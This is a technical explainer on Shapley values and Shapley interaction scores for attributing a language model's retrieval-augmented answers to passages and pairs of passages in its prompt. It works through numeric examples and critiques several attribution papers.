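# Shapley interaction scores for pairs of passages in a language model's context

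## Why pairs of passages need a score of their own

Shapley interaction scores measure how much two parts of a language model's prompt depend on each other in supporting the model's response. They come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants. Decision theorists developed the first of these scores in the 1990s for criteria that overlap or reinforce each other. Machine-learning researchers later adopted them to explain models' predictions.

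The application to prompts comes from retrieval-augmented generation, a common way of using language models in which a search system fetches passages relevant to a question and the model receives both in one prompt. A person who reads the answer may want to know which passages it came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task context attribution and distinguishes it from ordinary citation. The passages that caused the model to write a statement may not be the ones that support it, because the model can misread a passage or write a statement without drawing on a passage that supports it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists the task's uses as assigning credit to sources, finding text that a user can cut from the prompt, and detecting some kinds of planted text.

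### A prompt as a game

Suppose a model is given a few retrieved passages and asked "Which town does the Orla pump come from?", and it answers "Tarnby". Both names are invented, so the answer has to come from the passages rather than the model's training. To find out which passages matter, a researcher removes some of them (an ablation), runs the model on the shortened prompt and measures how strongly it still supports the original answer.

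Let n be the number of passages, and let the value function v(S) be that measurement when only the passages in the set S are present. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the model generates the original output from the passages in S, but other measures also work. The examples here use a crude measure, where v(S) is 1 if the model still gives the answer and 0 if it does not.

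A function that attaches a number to every subset of a group is a cooperative game. The passages are the players, and v(S) is what the players in S achieve together. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to share out the result. Start from an empty prompt and add the passages one at a time in random order. Each passage earns the change in v at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. As a formula, the Shapley value of passage i is

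φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T of passages that does not contain i. T is the background set: the other passages that are present while one measures the effect of i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the passages in T come before i in a random order, since there are |T|! ways to arrange those before it and (n − |T| − 1)! ways to arrange those after.

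*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) shows what goes wrong with a simpler way of averaging than the Shapley value. In its example, three players achieve 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 together achieve 3, players 1 and 3 achieve 5, players 2 and 3 achieve 7, and all three achieve 8. If each player's score is the average result of the groups that contain that player, the scores are 4.25, 5 and 6. These add up to 15.25, although the three players together achieve only 8. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to every group but receives 4.25, and would receive more if player 2 became more productive. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5.

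Four axioms rule out such results. For passages they read as follows.

- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two measurements, for instance one for each of two sentences in the response, then every passage's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for the two.
- Symmetry: two passages get equal scores if adding either one to any background set that contains neither has the same effect.
- Dummy: a passage that adds the same amount to every background set gets that amount as its score. A passage that never changes v gets zero.
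- Efficiency: the scores of all passages add up to v(all passages) − v(no passages). Game theorists usually set v(no passages) to zero, but a language model may lean towards an answer before it has read anything.

The Shapley value is the only score for single passages that satisfies all four.

### Two prompts with the same Shapley values

Suppose two prompts each contain two passages, A and B, and ask where the Orla pump is made. In the first prompt, both passages state, in different words, that the pump is made in Tarnby. Either is enough for the model to answer, so they are redundant. In the second, A states that a firm called Lindqvist makes the Orla pump, and B states that Lindqvist makes all its pumps in Tarnby. The model needs both passages to answer, so they are jointly necessary.

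| Passages present | v when either suffices | v when both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders to average over. When either passage suffices, the one added first raises v from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. A and B each come first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. When both are necessary, the passage added first adds nothing and the second raises v from 0 to 1. Each comes second in one of the two orders, so both Shapley values are again 1/2.

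A user who wants a shorter prompt can delete either passage from the first prompt and keep the answer, but deleting either passage from the second loses it. Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases, even with more passages, because each of m passages has a value of 1/m whether they are redundant or jointly necessary. Wang and colleagues call the redundant case an existence game and the jointly necessary case a unanimity game, and prove that their search method, when it uses Shapley values, finds all the passages involved in either. The Shapley value is therefore good for finding the passages that matter, but it doesn't show how they work together.

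Both situations are common in retrieval. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that the content a model needs may appear in several retrieved documents. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for paying the sources of AI-written search answers, builds on the observation that sources supply both overlapping and complementary information.

Two scores that take less computation fail in a different way. A passage's leave-one-out score is the drop in v from removing it from the full prompt. This score is 1 for both jointly necessary passages and 0 for both redundant ones, the same as for an irrelevant passage. The second score comes from showing the model one passage alone, which gives 1 to each redundant passage and 0 to each jointly necessary one. Each score misses one kind of useful passage, but the difference between the scores distinguishes the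 two kinds and leads to a score for pairs.

### The pair effect

The pair effect of passages i and j against a background set T is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The second discrete derivative is the amount that passage i adds when passage j is present minus the amount that i adds when j is absent. Swapping i and j leaves it unchanged. With only two passages and an empty background, it equals a passage's leave-one-out score minus the score of that passage alone. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the redundant passages and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the jointly necessary ones, so the same four measurements provide the number that the Shapley value could not.

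In *shapiq*, a software package for computing such scores, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) interpret a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018) compare positive interaction to taking a minimum and negative interaction to taking a maximum in *An interaction index for multichoice games*. This comparison is exact for the two prompts. If each passage counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, v is the minimum of the two numbers when both passages are necessary and the maximum when either suffices.

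A negative pair effect can also come from conflict between passages. Suppose A alone produces the answer, B alone does not, and B contradicts A so firmly that the model drops the answer when it sees both. The pair effect is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as for two passages that repeat each other. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies pair effects to the inputs of robot-control models, treats a negative value as a sign of redundancy or suppression.

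A pair effect of zero means that the two passages' contributions add. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example in which a model generated a response about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the response. Removing both changed the log-odds of the response by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone, so single scores were enough for that pair. But one has to measure a pair to know whether its contributions add, and they probably don't when a question requires the model to combine facts from several documents.

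### Möbius coefficients

With three or more passages it helps to break v into pieces, one for each group. The Möbius coefficient a(T) is the part of v that appears only when every passage in T is present and that no smaller subset of T accounts for. One computes it by adding and subtracting v over the subsets S of T:

a(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S).

A single passage's coefficient is v({i}) − v(no passages), and a pair's coefficient is the pair effect when the context contains no other passages. The coefficients of all groups contained in S add up to v(S).

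In the Lindqvist example, the model needed both passages, A and B, to reach the answer. If we add a passage C, which states directly that the Orla pump comes from Tarnby, the model can reach the answer from C alone or from A and B together.

| Passages present | v | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 |
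| A, B, C | 1 | −1 |

For the full prompt, the nonzero coefficients are 1 for C, 1 for the pair A and B, and −1 for the triple, so v = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The −1 is needed because C leads to the answer and so do A and B together, and the answer would otherwise be counted twice when all three are present. For A and C alone, only the coefficient of C is nonzero, so v = 1.

These coefficients also explain why the Shapley value didn't distinguish between the two earlier prompts. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) restates John Harsanyi's 1963 theorem that the Shapley value divides each Möbius coefficient equally among the members of its group. The jointly necessary passages have a single coefficient of 1 on the pair, so each gets 1/2. The redundant passages have a coefficient of 1 each and −1 on the pair, so each gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The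 Shapley value adds a passage's own coefficient to its shares of the group coefficients, and different combinations can have the same total. In the prompt with three passages, A and B get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each and C gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

### The background set matters

In the same three-passage prompt, the pair effect of A and B is +1 when C is absent. When C is present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, because C already gives the model the answer and A and B add nothing. The pair effect of A and C is 0 when B is absent and −1 when B is present, because A can substitute for C only when the prompt also contains B. A and B are therefore complementary only if nothing else in the prompt settles the question.

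In general, the pair effect against T is the Möbius coefficient of the pair plus the coefficients of all larger groups made up of the pair and some members of T. If every larger group containing the pair has a coefficient of zero, the pair effect is the same against every background. This is the case in Gevaert and Saeys's three-player example, where players 2 and 3 have a pair effect of +1 whether or not player 1 is present.

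In other cases a pair has one effect for each of the 2^(n − 2) background sets, or 256 effects for a prompt of ten passages. An interaction index is a rule that turns these effects into scores for pairs as well as for single passages, and the scores depend on how it averages them. In the example, A and B score +1 if only the empty background is used and 0 if only the full background is used. Weighting every background set equally favours medium-sized sets, because there are more of them. With ten passages, 70 of the 256 sets contain four passages and only one is empty. *IMPACT-VLA* samples background sets so that all sizes count equally, while *Game-Theoretic Interactions of Different Orders* (2020) keeps a separate average for each size.

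The four axioms determine the scores when only single passages are scored, but they don't determine how to divide credit between passages and pairs. For single passages, consider a game in which v is 1 when every passage in some group R is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to passages outside R, symmetry gives equal scores to those inside, and efficiency makes the scores add up to 1, so each member of R gets 1/|R|. Every value function with v(no passages) = 0 is a sum of such games weighted by its Möbius coefficients, so linearity determines the scores for all of them. When pairs are scored too, symmetry gives two jointly necessary passages the same score x, the pair gets a score y, and efficiency requires only that 2x + y = 1. Giving the pair all the credit satisfies this, and so does giving each passage 1/2 and the pair nothing. An index that gives every passage its Shapley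 value and every pair zero satisfies all four axioms as *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends them to groups, but it can't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. Choosing how to divide the credit therefore takes a further requirement. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) adds a rule for assigning the effects of larger groups, *Faith-Shap* requires the scores to predict v as closely as possible, and the older Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency for pairs.

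## What is removed and what is measured

The analyst defines the value function by choosing which response to score, what scale to use, and what the model sees in place of a removed passage. Pair scores depend on these choices, so two analysts using the same model, prompt and interaction index can get scores of opposite sign without either making a mistake.

### One fixed response or a new one each time

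Most methods keep the response to the full prompt and measure how probable it remains when the prompt is shorter. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the response consists of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, its log-probability given the passages in S is

v(S) = Σ log P( rₜ | question, S, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁ ).

*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum. The analyst feeds the original response to the model token by token and records the probability of each next token, a procedure called teacher forcing. This avoids random sampling, but it measures support for one particular wording, so a passage that states the same fact in other words may get less credit. The model also predicts each token with the earlier tokens of the response in its context, even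 if the passage they came from has been removed.

The alternative is to let the model write a new answer for each subset and have a language model grade it. *MaxShapley* uses this as its reference method. A correct answer can then be worded in any way, and the analyst doesn't need access to token probabilities, but the grader introduces errors. In one of the paper's tests, two answers that mean the same to a human reader received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs. A pair effect combines four grades. For example, two redundant passages might each lead to a correct answer that the grader gives 0.3, while the answer from the full prompt gets 1.0 and the answer without either passage gets 0. The pair effect is then 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0 = +0.4, so the passages look complementary.

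### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

Suppose the original response has a probability of 0.01 with no passages, 0.1 with only A, 0.1 with only B and 0.9 with both. An analyst can use these probabilities as they are, take their natural logarithms, or convert them to log-odds (logits), ln(p / (1 − p)). The last row of the table uses unrounded values.

| Passages present | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
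|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| A | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| B | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| A and B | 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| Pair effect | +0.71 | −0.11 | +2.00 |

The three columns describe the same model behaviour on different scales. On the probability scale, A adds 0.09 to an empty prompt and 0.8 to a prompt that contains B, so the two passages reinforce each other. The log-probability scale compares ratios instead of differences. A multiplies the probability by 10 on its own and by 9 when B is present, so the pair effect is ln(9/10), which suggests a slight overlap. On the log-odds scale, A multiplies the odds by 11 on its own and by 81 when B is present, so the pair effect is ln(81/11), or about 2.

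Part of the disagreement arises because a probability cannot exceed 1, so a log-probability cannot exceed 0. In the example, A and B each multiply the probability by 10, so the pair effect could reach zero only if the response became certain with both passages present. If each passage alone raised the probability to 0.2, the pair effect in log-probability would be at most ln(0.01 / 0.04) = −1.39. The pair effect is negative whenever the product of the two single-passage probabilities exceeds the probability with no passages. Some negative scores on this scale therefore reflect the upper limit on probability rather than any overlap in what the passages say.

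Log-odds have no ceiling, and they suit yes-or-no questions because independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds under Bayes' rule. However, they magnify small changes near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91, though a user would hardly notice the first. In the weather example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, two sentences contributed almost additively to the log-odds, but this may not hold on another scale.

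The sign of the pair effect is the same on every scale that rises with probability if the two passages are strictly jointly necessary or strictly redundant. If A does nothing on its own, v(A) equals v(no passages), and the pair effect against the empty background reduces to v(A and B) − v(B). Rescaling changes the size of this difference but not its sign. The same is true if A adds nothing once B is present, because the pair effect is then v(no passages) − v(A). The sign can depend on the scale when each passage helps on its own and the two together help more than either. In that case, some rising scales give a positive effect and others a negative one. Computing the pair effect on all three scales checks for this and takes no further model calls.

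### Two separate facts in one answer

Suppose a user asks where the Orla pump is made and who designed it, and passage A answers one half of the question and passage B the other. The probability of the whole response is the probability of its first half multiplied by the probability of its second half given the first. If each half has a probability of 0.9 with its passage and 0.1 without it, the response has a probability of 0.01 with no passages, 0.09 with only one and 0.81 with both.

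The pair effect in probability is 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.01 = +0.64, even though neither passage affects the other's half of the response. The complete response is unlikely when either passage is missing, so each passage raises its probability more when the other is present. Taking the logarithm turns the product of the two halves' probabilities into a sum. Each passage then adds ln 9, or about 2.2, whether or not the other is present, so the pair effect is zero. Log-odds for the whole response give +1.5 because, like probability, they treat the response as a single event.

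Probability is the more useful measure for someone who needs the complete answer, because it reflects the need for both passages. Log-probability, or a separate score for each statement, is better for finding out whether the model combined the passages to reach a single statement. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for the probability of each token separately and then adds them up. By linearity, the totals are the Shapley values of the summed token probabilities. If each half of the answer were one token, the sums would be 0.2 with neither passage, 1.0 with either one alone and 1.8 with both, so the pair effect would be zero, unlike the pair effect on the probability of the whole answer.

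Real responses are only roughly additive in log-probability, because a passage rarely affects only its own half of the answer. Nematov and colleagues give an example in which one document states what a magical loom can do and the other begins "It also has the ability to". Without the first document, "It" has nothing to refer to, and the model may not connect the second ability with the loom.

### What takes the place of a missing passage

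The simplest ablation deletes the passage, which also moves every later passage forward. In their prompt, Randl and colleagues number the documents and tell the model that they are ordered from most to least relevant. If each subset is renumbered from 1, deleting document 1 moves document 2 into the position described as most relevant. The change in v then reflects both the loss of document 1 and the higher stated relevance of the remaining documents.

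Removing a passage moves later passages forward, which can create an interaction between unrelated passages. Suppose a prompt contains A, B and C in that order, only C supports the response, and C contributes an extra amount b when it comes first. C is third when A and B are both present, second when one of them is, and first when neither is. The bonus therefore appears only in the last term of the pair effect, v(C), which gives A and B a pair effect of +b. If C's contribution instead changed by the same amount with each change in place, the position effects would cancel out.

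Replacing the passage with filler text keeps the other passages in place, but the model also processes the filler, and a blank or meaningless document may disrupt its output. Randl and colleagues compared four kinds of filler, though they replaced single tokens rather than passages, and did so in the retriever, the part of the system that searches for documents. They tested how well the resulting scores predicted which tokens mattered when masked. For one retriever, a token that stands for unknown words scored 0.73 on this test and a masking token 0.61. For the other, the unknown-word token scored 0.50 and a padding token 0.41. Differences this large are a reason to try more than one filler for passages too.

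The analyst also has to decide whether the remaining passages keep their order. If they do, the scores apply to the prompt as written. Shuffling the passages for every call and averaging the results gives scores that don't depend on one particular order, but it makes each measurement noisier. A pair effect combines four measurements, so if their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error in the pair effect has a standard deviation of 2σ.

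### The empty prompt and what the model already knows

Subtracting v(no passages) from every value, so that the empty prompt scores zero, doesn't change a pair effect, because the constant is added twice and subtracted twice. But the pair effect can depend heavily on how far the empty prompt's value lies below the others. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.9 with passage A, with passage B, and with both. If its probability without passages is 0.01, the pair effect is −4.5 in log-probability and −0.89 in probability. If it is one in a million, the pair effect is −13.7 in log-probability and −0.90 in probability. Long responses full of unusual names are very improbable without the passages, so log-probability scores from different questions are hard to compare.

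The score of the empty prompt also depends on what the model learned in training. The table again uses the two Lindqvist passages, A on who makes the Orla pump and B on where Lindqvist makes its pumps. As before, v is either 1 or 0.

| What the model already knows | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| who makes the pump | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
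| where Lindqvist makes pumps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both facts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The passages have the same content in every row, and a reader who knew neither fact would need both passages. The interaction disappears once the model can recall one of the facts without its passage. A high v(no passages) shows that the model can recall both facts, but the value stays at zero when it can recall only one. In that case, one passage alone produces an answer that the passage does not contain.

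Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this problem for scores of single passages. They took 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark and added six passages to each. Three passages came from a collection of texts on which they then fine-tuned (further trained) the models, and three from a collection they kept out of this training. They ran four attribution methods on three models before and after fine-tuning. Scores from the three methods that use the log-probability of the response shifted downwards after fine-tuning. Scores from the fourth method, which uses the model's internal representations, changed only slightly.

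The rankings of the passages changed too. Trinh and colleagues measured the overlap between the rankings before and after fine-tuning on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places, and found values between 0.34 and 0.56. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so at the low end almost no agreement remained. Fine-tuning changes more than the facts a model knows, so some of the change in rankings may have other causes. Trinh and colleagues also adapted each method to label passages as already learned or new. The best result was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.5.

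Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that supports a correct answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its content. That is reasonable for a user who wants evidence for a claim and might discard a useful source because of a low score. But v measures whether the model needs the passage to produce the response, and a model that has learned the fact does not need it. As they point out, removing a passage from the prompt does not remove the knowledge from the model. They did not test pair scores, but pair scores combine the same measurements and, as the table shows, can vanish for the same reason.

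### Duplicate, complementary and bridging documents

Nematov and colleagues examined how Shapley values behave when documents depend on each other. For each query, they computed exact Shapley values from all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of ten documents, using log-probability as v. The models were versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama with three to eight billion parameters.

One experiment used 100 queries from each of two public question sets, one general and one biomedical. Of the ten documents for each query, five could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but useless, and one was irrelevant. For every k from 2 to 5, the experiment compared the k documents whose joint removal lowers v the most with the k documents that had the highest Shapley values. These sets overlapped by 70 to 82 per cent. When leave-one-out scores were used instead of Shapley values, the overlap was 52 to 76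 per cent. The best estimates of the Shapley values from only 100 subsets did about as well as the exact values.

If the documents' contributions added up, the highest Shapley values would always identify the right set. The shortfall therefore shows that ordinary retrieved documents interact, at least in log-probability, but not in which direction. Nematov and colleagues also attribute the shortfall to dependencies between documents. They add that the Shapley axioms generally fail in this setting because v is not additive, but this confuses two kinds of additivity. The additivity axiom concerns adding two games together, and exact Shapley values satisfy it for any v.

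To study the dependencies directly, they wrote 20 queries for each of three situations, using invented places and people so that the models could not already know the answers. In the redundant queries, two near-duplicate documents each contained the answer. In the complementary queries, two documents each supplied a different part of the answer. In the third group, which they call synergy, one document identified something the model needed to use the other. A language model judge accepted at least 85 per cent of the responses for every model in every situation.

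With Mistral, Nematov and colleagues placed the two relevant documents ahead of eight irrelevant ones and ran each query with the relevant pair in both orders. When the two were duplicates, the first consistently scored higher. They call this position bias, but their example suggests a further cause. Two documents describe greetings in a place called Blimpton, one using the phrase "touching elbows" and the other "elbow-touch greeting". In both orders, the response followed the wording of whichever came first. The score measures support for the exact response, so the document the model copied would score higher even if position had no effect on the measurement itself. Scoring the same response under both orders would separate the two explanations.

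Other evidence on order is mixed. Randl and colleagues shuffled ten documents and found that credit followed content rather than position, which they attributed to their short prompts. But length cannot explain why their result differs from that of Nematov and colleagues, whose examples are even shorter. Those examples are single sentences, while Randl and colleagues' documents averaged roughly 50 to 90 words. A more likely reason is that position matters most when the documents are otherwise equal, as duplicates are. *MaxShapley* reports an order effect for a model that scores how well sources support an answer. On 30 questions with exactly two relevant sources, agreement with human labels was 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when those sources came first than when all the sources were in random order.

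For the complementary queries, all the methods identified both relevant documents. Nematov and colleagues add that utility values alone cannot distinguish complementary documents from duplicates, because in both cases one document has a high value and the other a slightly lower one. This is true of single-document scores, but the values of the subsets do distinguish the two cases. The table shows idealised log-probabilities for the three situations.

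| Situation | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Shapley values | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| duplicates | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 and 4 | −8 |
| complementary | −8 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| jointly necessary | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 4 and 4 | +8 |

The Shapley values are identical even though the pair effects differ as much as possible. Exact Shapley values require v for all 1,024 subsets, including the four in each row, so the researchers could have computed the pair effects without another model call. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues do name Shapley interactions as a possible way forward in their slides on the same experiments, *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

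In their complementary example, the question asks which two functions the loom performs, but the response shown for both orders is that it "performs two functions", without naming either. If this is the whole response they scored, the model could have taken it from the question, so the example is little evidence about complementary documents.

One of the synergy queries asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. Document A states that this is Lyra Vael, and document B gives Lyra Vael's salary. Every method scored B much higher than A, and swapping the documents made no difference. Averages over all the synergy queries showed the same pattern for all three models. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the bridging document, which leads to the answer but doesn't contain it.

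The paper defines synergy as a situation in which neither document is useful alone. If the value function v had fit that definition, symmetry would have made the documents' exact Shapley values equal. The scores are unequal, so v did not fit it, probably because of teacher forcing. The response names Lyra Vael before it gives her salary, so the model has already read the name when it predicts the salary, and A adds nothing at that point. A can only help predict the name itself, which also appears in B.

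Suppose, as an invented example, that the name has a log-probability of −7 with neither document, −0.1 whenever A is present and −1 with B alone, while the salary has −8 without B and −0.2 with it. Then v is −15 with no documents, −8.1 with A, −1.2 with B and −0.3 with both. The Shapley values are 3.9 for A and 10.8 for B, the same imbalance that Nematov and colleagues found. The pair effect is −0.3 + 8.1 + 1.2 − 15 = −6, which would mark the two steps of one chain of reasoning as redundant, so replacing Shapley values with pair scores would not be enough here.

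A better test would score only the salary, without the name in front of it, and include a document with another actor's salary so that the model couldn't just pick the only salary in the prompt. Another of the synergy questions, about the weather in a country's capital, has such a decoy, a report of the weather in a different town.

### A value function without joint necessity

*MaxShapley* avoids ablation altogether. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source i supports each key point j. With sᵢⱼ for this support score and wⱼ for the weight of the key point, the value of a set of sources is

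v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ max over i in S of sᵢⱼ.

Each key point counts only its best source, and the empty set has a value of zero by definition. Exact Shapley values therefore take little compute. They also don't depend on the answering model's prior knowledge, because a source gets credit for supporting a statement even if the model could have written it without that source. In that respect, this scoring resembles what Trinh and colleagues ask for.

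The formula also settles the sign of every pair effect in advance. Consider one key point, two sources with support a and b, where a is at least as large as b, and a background set whose best support is m. The source with support b never raises the maximum when the other is present, so max(m, a, b) equals max(m, a). The pair effect is

max(m, a, b) − max(m, a) − max(m, b) + m = m − max(m, b).

This is zero if b is at most m and negative otherwise. The weights are not negative, so the sum over key points cannot be positive. Two sources can therefore be redundant or independent in this game, but never jointly necessary.

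Suppose the only key point is that the Orla pump comes from Tarnby, and the scoring model gives 0.3 to the passage about the maker and 0.3 to the passage about the maker's location. Together the passages prove the statement, but the formula still gives the pair 0.3, so their pair effect is −0.3. If the answer mentions Lindqvist, the model may split the answer into two key points, one for each passage. The pair effect is then about zero and both passages get full credit, but the score doesn't show that the conclusion needed both.

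This loss may be acceptable for payments. On 100 questions that take two steps to answer, the overlap between the highest-scoring sources and those that human annotators had marked as relevant was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method used 5.4 per cent of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values by grading an answer for every subset. But the annotators only judged whether each source was relevant, so the test could not reveal a missing interaction.

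*MaxShapley* also proposes a variant that rewards corroboration. The first source to support a point counts for 1 and each further source counts for λ, a number between 0 and 1. For two sources that fully support the same point and no others, the pair effect is (1 + λ) − 1 − 1 + 0 = λ − 1, which is still negative, or zero if λ is 1. Averaging pair effects that are never positive cannot give a positive score, so an analyst who wants to detect joint necessity needs a different v.

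## The Shapley interaction index: how much one passage matters when another is present

For a given v, a pair of passages has a separate pair effect for every background set. The Shapley interaction index (SII) averages these effects into one score. The score for pairs predates its use in decision theory. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal trace it to a 1972 article by the game theorist Guillermo Owen in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to groups of any size in 1997. Grabisch and Roubens derived the index from axioms in their 1999 paper, *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. They wrote that, as far as they knew, game theorists had never considered interaction, although they cited Owen's article for a different idea.

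### A weighted average of pair effects

For two passages i and j, the index is

SII(i, j) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every background set T that contains neither i nor j. The weights add up to 1. In a prompt with four passages, the score for A and B averages over four background sets.

| Background set | Weight |
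|---|---|
| none | 1/3 |
| C | 1/6 |
| D | 1/6 |
| C and D | 1/3 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues explain that these weights come from a random order. We fuse A and B into one player, shuffle it with C and D, and measure the pair effect of A and B against the background of whatever comes before it. The fused player comes first, second or third with probability 1/3 each. If it comes first, the background is empty, and if it comes last, the background is both C and D. If it comes second, the background is equally likely to be C or D, so each gets a weight of 1/6.

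With n passages, the fused player has n − 1 equally likely positions, so every size of background set gets the same total weight. In a prompt of ten passages, the empty background set gets a weight of 1/9, and the 70 background sets with four passages get a combined weight of 1/9.

One can also compute the index by shuffling all the passages separately and using only the orders in which A and B are next to each other. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) writes the index this way, but its formula counts the remaining orders as zero without correcting for this. A and B are neighbours in only 2/n of the orders of n passages, so the printed formula gives half the index for four passages and a fifth of it for ten.

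In the earlier prompt with three passages, where the model could answer from C alone or from A and B together, each pair has two background sets, each with a weight of 1/2. A and B had pair effects of +1 and 0, so their score is +1/2. A and C had pair effects of 0 and −1, so their score is −1/2, and B and C have the same score. The score for A and B is positive because the model needs both to answer without C, and the other two are negative because C can replace A and B.

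### The recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens start from linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom for groups, under which a passage that adds the same amount to every background set has a score of zero with every other passage. They then add a recursive axiom, which ties the scores of groups to the scores of single passages. For a pair, it requires that

SII(A, B) = (A's Shapley value when B is always in the prompt) − (A's Shapley value when B is never in the prompt).

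In the three-passage example, if B is always present, either A or C is enough to complete the answer, so A has a Shapley value of 1/2. If B is never present, A contributes nothing, so its value is 0. The difference is 1/2, as before. Swapping A and B gives the same result.

Neither number is A's Shapley value in the original prompt, which is 1/6, and their average is 1/4. In a random order of all three passages, B comes before A half the time. When it does, the chance that C also comes before A rises to two in three, and A adds nothing if C is already there. The recursive axiom fixes whether B is present before the other passages are shuffled, so B's presence doesn't affect their order.

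The formula for SII follows from the axiom. When B is always present, A's Shapley value is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {A, B}) − v(T ∪ {B}) over background sets T. When B is never present, it is an average of v(T ∪ {A}) − v(T) with the same weights. Subtracting the second difference from the first for each T gives the pair effect, so SII is the weighted average of these pair effects. The weights are those of the Shapley value for n − 1 passages, because only the passages other than B are shuffled.

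This derivation assumes that single passages receive their Shapley values. Grabisch and Roubens also show what the axioms imply without that assumption. Linearity makes each pair score a weighted sum of the values v(S). The dummy axiom requires the score for i and j to be zero in every game where i changes nothing, so the weight on each set containing i must be the negative of the weight on the same set without i. The same holds for j, so the score is a weighted sum of pair effects. Symmetry then gives all background sets of the same size the same weight. The recursive axiom determines the pair weights for n passages from the single-passage weights for n − 1.

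The four axioms allow more than one choice of single-passage weights, and different weights lead to a different index. Adding efficiency for single scores to the axioms gives the Shapley weights, as in the restatement of the theorem by Ridaoui and colleagues.

Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive axiom less natural than Shapley's original ones, because it serves mainly to make the index unique. Fujimoto and colleagues call it "tailor-made" and derive SII without it. Their derivation uses partnerships, groups whose members change nothing until all of them are present. If A and B form a partnership, their pair score must equal the Shapley value they would have as a single player.

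This condition is easy to judge for retrieved text. In the three-passage prompt, neither A nor B is useful without the other. If the search system had returned them as one passage, that passage and C would each have been enough for the answer, and each would have had a Shapley value of 1/2. The pair score of A and B is therefore the credit their text would have earned as a single passage. Most pairs are not partnerships, and the recursive axiom gives a more direct interpretation of their scores.

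### Why the scores do not add up

SII also has a short form in terms of Möbius coefficients, the parts of v that belong to each group of passages:

SII(i, j) = Σ a(T) / (|T| − 1),

where the sum runs over every group T that contains both i and j. The coefficient a(T) affects the pair effect only when all the other members of T are in the background. In the random order, this means that the fused player comes last among the |T| − 1 players that make up the group, which has a probability of 1/(|T| − 1). For A and B in the example, the pair's own coefficient of 1 counts in full and the triple's coefficient of −1 counts by half, so the score is 1 − 1/2.

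The scores for single passages and pairs together do not satisfy efficiency. The single scores are Shapley values, which already add up to v(all passages) − v(no passages), so the pair scores would have to sum to zero, and they rarely do. Two jointly necessary passages have single scores of 1/2 each and a pair score of +1, for a total of 2, although v only rises from 0 to 1. Two redundant passages have the same single scores and a pair score of −1, for a total of 0.

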